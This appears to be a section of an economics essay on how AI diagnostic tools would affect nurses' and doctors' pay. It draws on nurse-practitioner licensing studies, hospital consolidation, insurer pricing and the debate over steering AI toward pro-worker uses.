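Some American states let nurse practitioners (NPs) work without a doctor's oversight, which tests part of this example without AI. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* that where NPs had more independence, they earned more and doctors earned less. This suggests the two professions compete for some of the same work.

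More recent research confirms the gain for NPs but not the loss for doctors. Dillender and colleagues studied states that granted NPs full independence in the 2010s. In the 2022 version of their paper, NPs' earnings rose by about 6 percent in the first two years and stayed about 5 percent higher afterward. Two years after the change, employers were advertising about 30 percent more jobs for NPs, but there was no sign that more NPs were working. These results are close to the closed-entry case. If demand has an elasticity of 1.5, a 5 percent raise with no new workers implies that demand grew by about 8 percent. The increase in advertised jobs was much larger, but it covers only vacancies, not all jobs.

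Oddly, pay rose about two years before the advertisements did. One possible reason is that NPs and their employers no longer had to pay for a doctor's oversight. If so, some of the NPs' early gain came directly from doctors.

Dillender and colleagues found a possible initial dip in doctors' earnings but no clear lasting effect, and no change in registered nurses' pay. Bhai and Mitchell (2025), in *New evidence on the labor market effects of scope of practice laws*, also found that independence raised NPs' earnings and did not change doctors'. The two studies used the same census survey over the same years, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one study alone. The survey also caps the highest incomes it reports, which makes a fall in doctors' pay harder to detect.

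The older and newer results could both be right. The shortage of doctors has grown, and a doctor with a six-week waiting list loses nothing when some of the people on it see an NP instead. Doctors who own clinics can also profit by hiring mid-level workers. AI might hurt doctors more than letting NPs practice independently did, because software could let many more people diagnose at once, and some patients might skip the clinic altogether.

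### What employers can keep

The worked example assumes that clinics compete for staff. If one hospital system employs most of the nurses in a town, it has to pay a nurse only slightly more than her next best offer, however much she produces with AI. Economists call this wage-setting power monopsony.

Hospital mergers show how much competition among employers can affect pay. In *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, Prager and Schmitt (2021) sorted mergers by how much they reduced the number of competing employers in an area. Pay growth slowed only after the mergers that reduced competition most, and only for workers whose skills were specific to the industry. Four years after such a merger, nurses and pharmacy workers earned 6.8 percent less than they would have without it, and other skilled workers earned 4 percent less, according to a summary by the health research foundation NIHCM (2021).

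Mergers can also disrupt a hospital in ways that hold down pay. To rule this out, Prager and Schmitt looked at mergers between hospitals in different labor markets, which left nurses with as many possible employers as before. Pay growth didn't slow after those mergers. When the merging hospitals were in the same labor market, it slowed less where unions were strong. A loss of 6.8 percent would cancel nearly all of the 7.7 percent that nurses gain from AI in the closed-entry case.

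Mergers are only one way for a few employers to come to dominate a town. CEPR's *Growing consolidation in local hospital markets is limiting nurses wage growth* therefore measured the change in hospital concentration in each metropolitan area, whatever the cause. It also found that nurses' pay grew more slowly as concentration rose, most clearly in smaller metropolitan areas. These areas often have few doctors, which is where the new middle class thesis otherwise looks most promising.

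How a nurse gets permission to diagnose also affects her bargaining power. Dillender and colleagues found that when NPs were allowed to practice independently, the share who were self-employed rose by 1.8 percentage points from a base of about 3 percent. NPs also seem to have moved from hospitals to clinics and urgent care centers. An NP who can open her own practice can ask a hospital for more money. But a registered nurse who diagnoses under her hospital's standing order loses that authority when she leaves, so the hospital has less reason to share the gain with her.

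Employers may also choose technology to strengthen their bargaining position over pay. Acemoglu and colleagues point to evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a clinic takes in $100 an hour and pays $50 of it to staff whose skills are hard to replace. With a worse system that anyone can operate, it would take in only $95 but pay staff $40. The owners' share would rise from $50 to $55, so they would prefer the worse system even though it leaves less money to divide. They might regret the choice if the clinic lost patients to a better-run competitor.

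### Insurers and patients

In the worked example, the price of a visit falls in every case, but Medicare sets its prices by rule and private insurers negotiate theirs in advance. If AI cuts the clinic's cost per visit by 20 percent and the price stays the same, the clinic keeps the difference at first. Insurers gain when they next reduce what they pay. Insured patients may pay about the same per visit, though competition between insurers should eventually lower their premiums. People without insurance gain sooner if the clinic cuts its prices.

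Kleiner and colleagues found that this kind of saving reaches whoever pays the bill. They examined insurance claims for well-child visits, which are routine checkups for children who aren't ill. Stricter limits on NPs raised the price of a visit by 3 to 16 percent, and the researchers found no evidence that the limits made care better or safer. Looser rules went with higher pay for NPs and lower prices for patients and insurers. Both are possible because an hour of an NP's time costs much less than the hour of a doctor's time it replaces. Checkups are simple, so the result may not hold for harder cases.

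Wallace, Bhai and Hughes (2025), in *The effects of nurse practitioner scope of practice laws*, report a much bigger saving. The total cost of care for people with diabetes in urban areas fell by about 20 percent after states gave NPs full independence. Some saving is plausible, because regular checks can prevent expensive complications such as kidney failure. But 20 percent is surprisingly large, given how little these laws changed NPs' share of all visits. In the veterans' emergency departments that Chan and Chen studied, NPs made care more expensive because they ordered more tests. A cheaper worker doesn't always make treatment cheaper, so insurers will want to know the total cost of care before they pay for nurses with AI.

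For many patients the price matters less than getting an appointment. A patient who lives two hours from a doctor saves a day's wages if a nurse nearby can treat him, but that gain doesn't appear in pay and price data.

### What the AI company can charge

Agweyu and colleagues calculated that running the AI model in the Kenyan trial cost an average of four cents per patient. If several companies offer equally good models, competition should push the price toward that cost, and most of the gain would go to people other than the model companies. But four cents covers only the use of the model, and a supplier also has to build the tool into the clinic's record system, keep it up to date and perhaps insure against its mistakes. Doctronic initially charged $4 for each prescription renewal in Utah, a hundred times the model's cost per patient in Kenya.

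A company without competitors could charge far more, as the closed-entry case illustrates. Once most nurses have the software, the price of a visit has fallen to 0.86. A nurse without it handles one visit for every 1.25 her colleagues handle, so she earns 0.86 and they earn 1.08 before the fee. She would therefore pay up to 0.22 for the software, about a fifth of what she would bring in with it. If the company charged that much, every nurse would still buy it, and all would end up 14 percent worse off than before AI. In practice the clinic would usually buy the software, but the fee would likewise leave less money for pay.

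Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model the effect of such a monopoly on the whole economy. The economy's output of ordinary goods and services is

output = *A* × (replaceable workers + AI)^α × (AI builders)^β × (other workers)^γ

where *A* is overall productivity and α, β and γ sum to 1. AI builders are people such as software architects, who can work either in the AI industry or outside it. Replaceable workers and AI add together inside the first bracket, so firms use whichever is cheaper, and these workers can't earn more than the AI that does the same job costs. As AI improves, their pay falls, builders' pay rises faster than output and everyone else's pay rises in line with output.

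Jackson and Kanik count nurses and doctors among the other workers. But if AI can diagnose alone, diagnosis belongs in the first bracket, and nobody will earn much from it when a machine does it for a few cents. Any gain for nurses would then have to come from work AI can't do.

In the model, a monopoly supplier raises the price of AI, so firms adopt less of it. That partly protects replaceable workers' pay but leaves the economy with less to share. The government can cap the price or tax the profit. Early on, the monopoly's profit is too small to make up for what replaceable workers lose, so the government also has to tax AI builders. Later, the profit alone is enough. The model assumes that taxing pay doesn't discourage anyone from working, so real taxes would cost the economy more than the model implies.

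### Why the market might build too few tools for workers

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why companies may not sell, and employers may not buy, tools that raise workers' expertise, even if the tools are useful. Managers may prefer technology that weakens a union or makes well-paid staff easier to replace. Developers build what those managers buy, and the largest AI companies already specialize in selling automation. Start-ups follow them because they hope to sell their products, or themselves, to the same companies. A tool that helps a nurse learn may take years to develop, while software that cuts staff is ready now. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

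The last reason is the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. Leading AI companies aim to build AGI, which would outperform people at nearly all valuable work. Someone who expects it within a few years has little reason to spend those years building a tool for nurses. Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is a long way off, but their case for hurrying to help workers would be weaker if AGI were close.

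Acemoglu and colleagues have little evidence that the market underinvests. They admit that nobody has good estimates of how much investment goes into each kind of AI, and they rely on anecdotes and their own impressions. They treat the underinvestment as a fact in the Brookings version of the paper, but in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version they write only that market failures "may lead to" it. They could have put more stress on a better-defined problem. An employer that pays for a nurse to become more expert loses the benefit if she leaves for another hospital, so employers spend too little on such learning even when its benefit to society would exceed its cost.

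They propose nine remedies, starting with health care and education, where the government is the biggest customer. In 2023, public insurance paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion the US spent on health care. Medicare and Medicaid could pay for care by nurse practitioners and other non-physicians who use AI tools. Hospitals have adopted new technology quickly before. In 2009, Congress offered them money to adopt electronic records and set penalties for those that didn't. The share with electronic records rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. But doctors often passed the new record-keeping on to nurses, so fast adoption doesn't guarantee that nurses benefit.

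To use this buying power well, the government would need its own AI experts. Acemoglu and colleagues also propose that it fund research on how people and AI can work together well, and award some of the money through competitions. The federal government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024.

Other remedies would change what employers and AI companies find profitable. The US taxes firms more heavily for hiring people than for buying software, and Acemoglu and colleagues want to even this out. As an invented example, suppose a firm pays 25 percent tax on wages and 5 percent on software, and can get the same work done by a worker for $100 or by software for $110 before tax. After tax, the worker costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the firm buys the software even though it is less efficient. Most American hospitals are public or nonprofit and pay no income tax,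 so a payroll tax cut would matter more to them than changes to how firms deduct software. Stricter antitrust enforcement could keep AI companies from charging monopoly prices.

Two remedies would directly strengthen workers' position. The first would give workers and unions a say in how employers use AI, including for surveillance. The second would give workers some legal control over AI that companies train on their work. If a hospital used its best nurses' notes to train a diagnostic program, those nurses could ask to be paid for them. Organized workers can push back, as Hollywood's screenwriters did when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. They had welcomed word processors, which saved them effort, but AI threatened the storytelling skill they are paid for.

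The ninth remedy, looser licensing, would help registered nurses who could then treat doctors' patients, but nurse practitioners who already treat such patients would face more competition.

### The case against steering

Gans objects that Acemoglu and colleagues have a contradictory goal. They want technology to make more people capable and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable largely because few people have it. Gans compares AI that spreads expertise to education. Universal schooling made reading and writing less scarce and presumably cost scribes their advantage, yet few people would call it bad for workers. The worked example supports Gans. When the number of nurses doubles, each existing nurse loses about a third of her pay, but the total that nurses earn rises by 36 percent. Whether this is good for workers depends on whether one considers the existing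 nurses or nurses as a group.

The objection is weaker for AI that creates new kinds of work, because no one already has the expertise that the AI makes more common. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940. But new work doesn't always go to the people who need it. Until about 1980 much of it appeared in factories and offices, and since then it has mostly been professional, technical and managerial. A new specialty for nurses who work with AI might therefore require another degree.

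Gans also complains that the remedies amount to a list of policies the three economists like, with no clear link to a market failure. That criticism is fair for several of the remedies, such as building up expertise in government, but less fair for the tax proposal, which addresses a specific distortion.

Other critics doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will help workers. In *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, says a regulator would have to predict whether workers will use a tool or lose their jobs to it, how much more productive it will make firms, and what later inventions it will lead to. Large AI companies understand the technology better than regulators do, so they might also end up writing the rules to keep out competitors.

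The think tank would rather help the workers who lose out. It cites research on the automation of telephone switching in the US in the first half of the twentieth century. Many operators lost their jobs, and those who found new ones often earned less. But later generations of young women found other work at similar pay, so stopping the technology would have been a mistake. Supporting displaced workers is useful whether AI destroys many jobs or few, but it does not help a nurse become a diagnostician.

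The economist Noah Smith makes a similar argument on the blog Noahpinion. In 2026, he refused to sign a statement by prominent economists that called for steering AI "in a direction that complements humans." Acemoglu, who had helped revise the statement, signed it. Smith points out that even inventors misjudge how their inventions will affect jobs, and that overall employment of young Americans has hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, likewise argues that the effects are too unpredictable for the government to plan around.

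These are strong arguments against having officials decide which AI research should go ahead. They are weaker against changing what public insurance pays for, because Medicare has to decide that anyway. If it refuses to pay when a registered nurse uses AI to diagnose a patient, it favors doctors, and if it pays for AI that works alone, it favors the AI company. Medicare could start by paying for diagnoses by nurses using AI in a few regions and compare patients' health and total costs with those elsewhere. It wouldn't have to predict how the technology will develop, and it could stop if the results were bad.

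Paying more for such visits would not be enough by itself. Dillender and colleagues suggest that states wanting better access to care should also expand NP training or help repay the loans of NPs who agree to work there. Otherwise, much of the extra demand raises the pay of existing NPs, and patients still have trouble getting an appointment. Training more NPs increases the amount of care available, but it also increases competition for each job.
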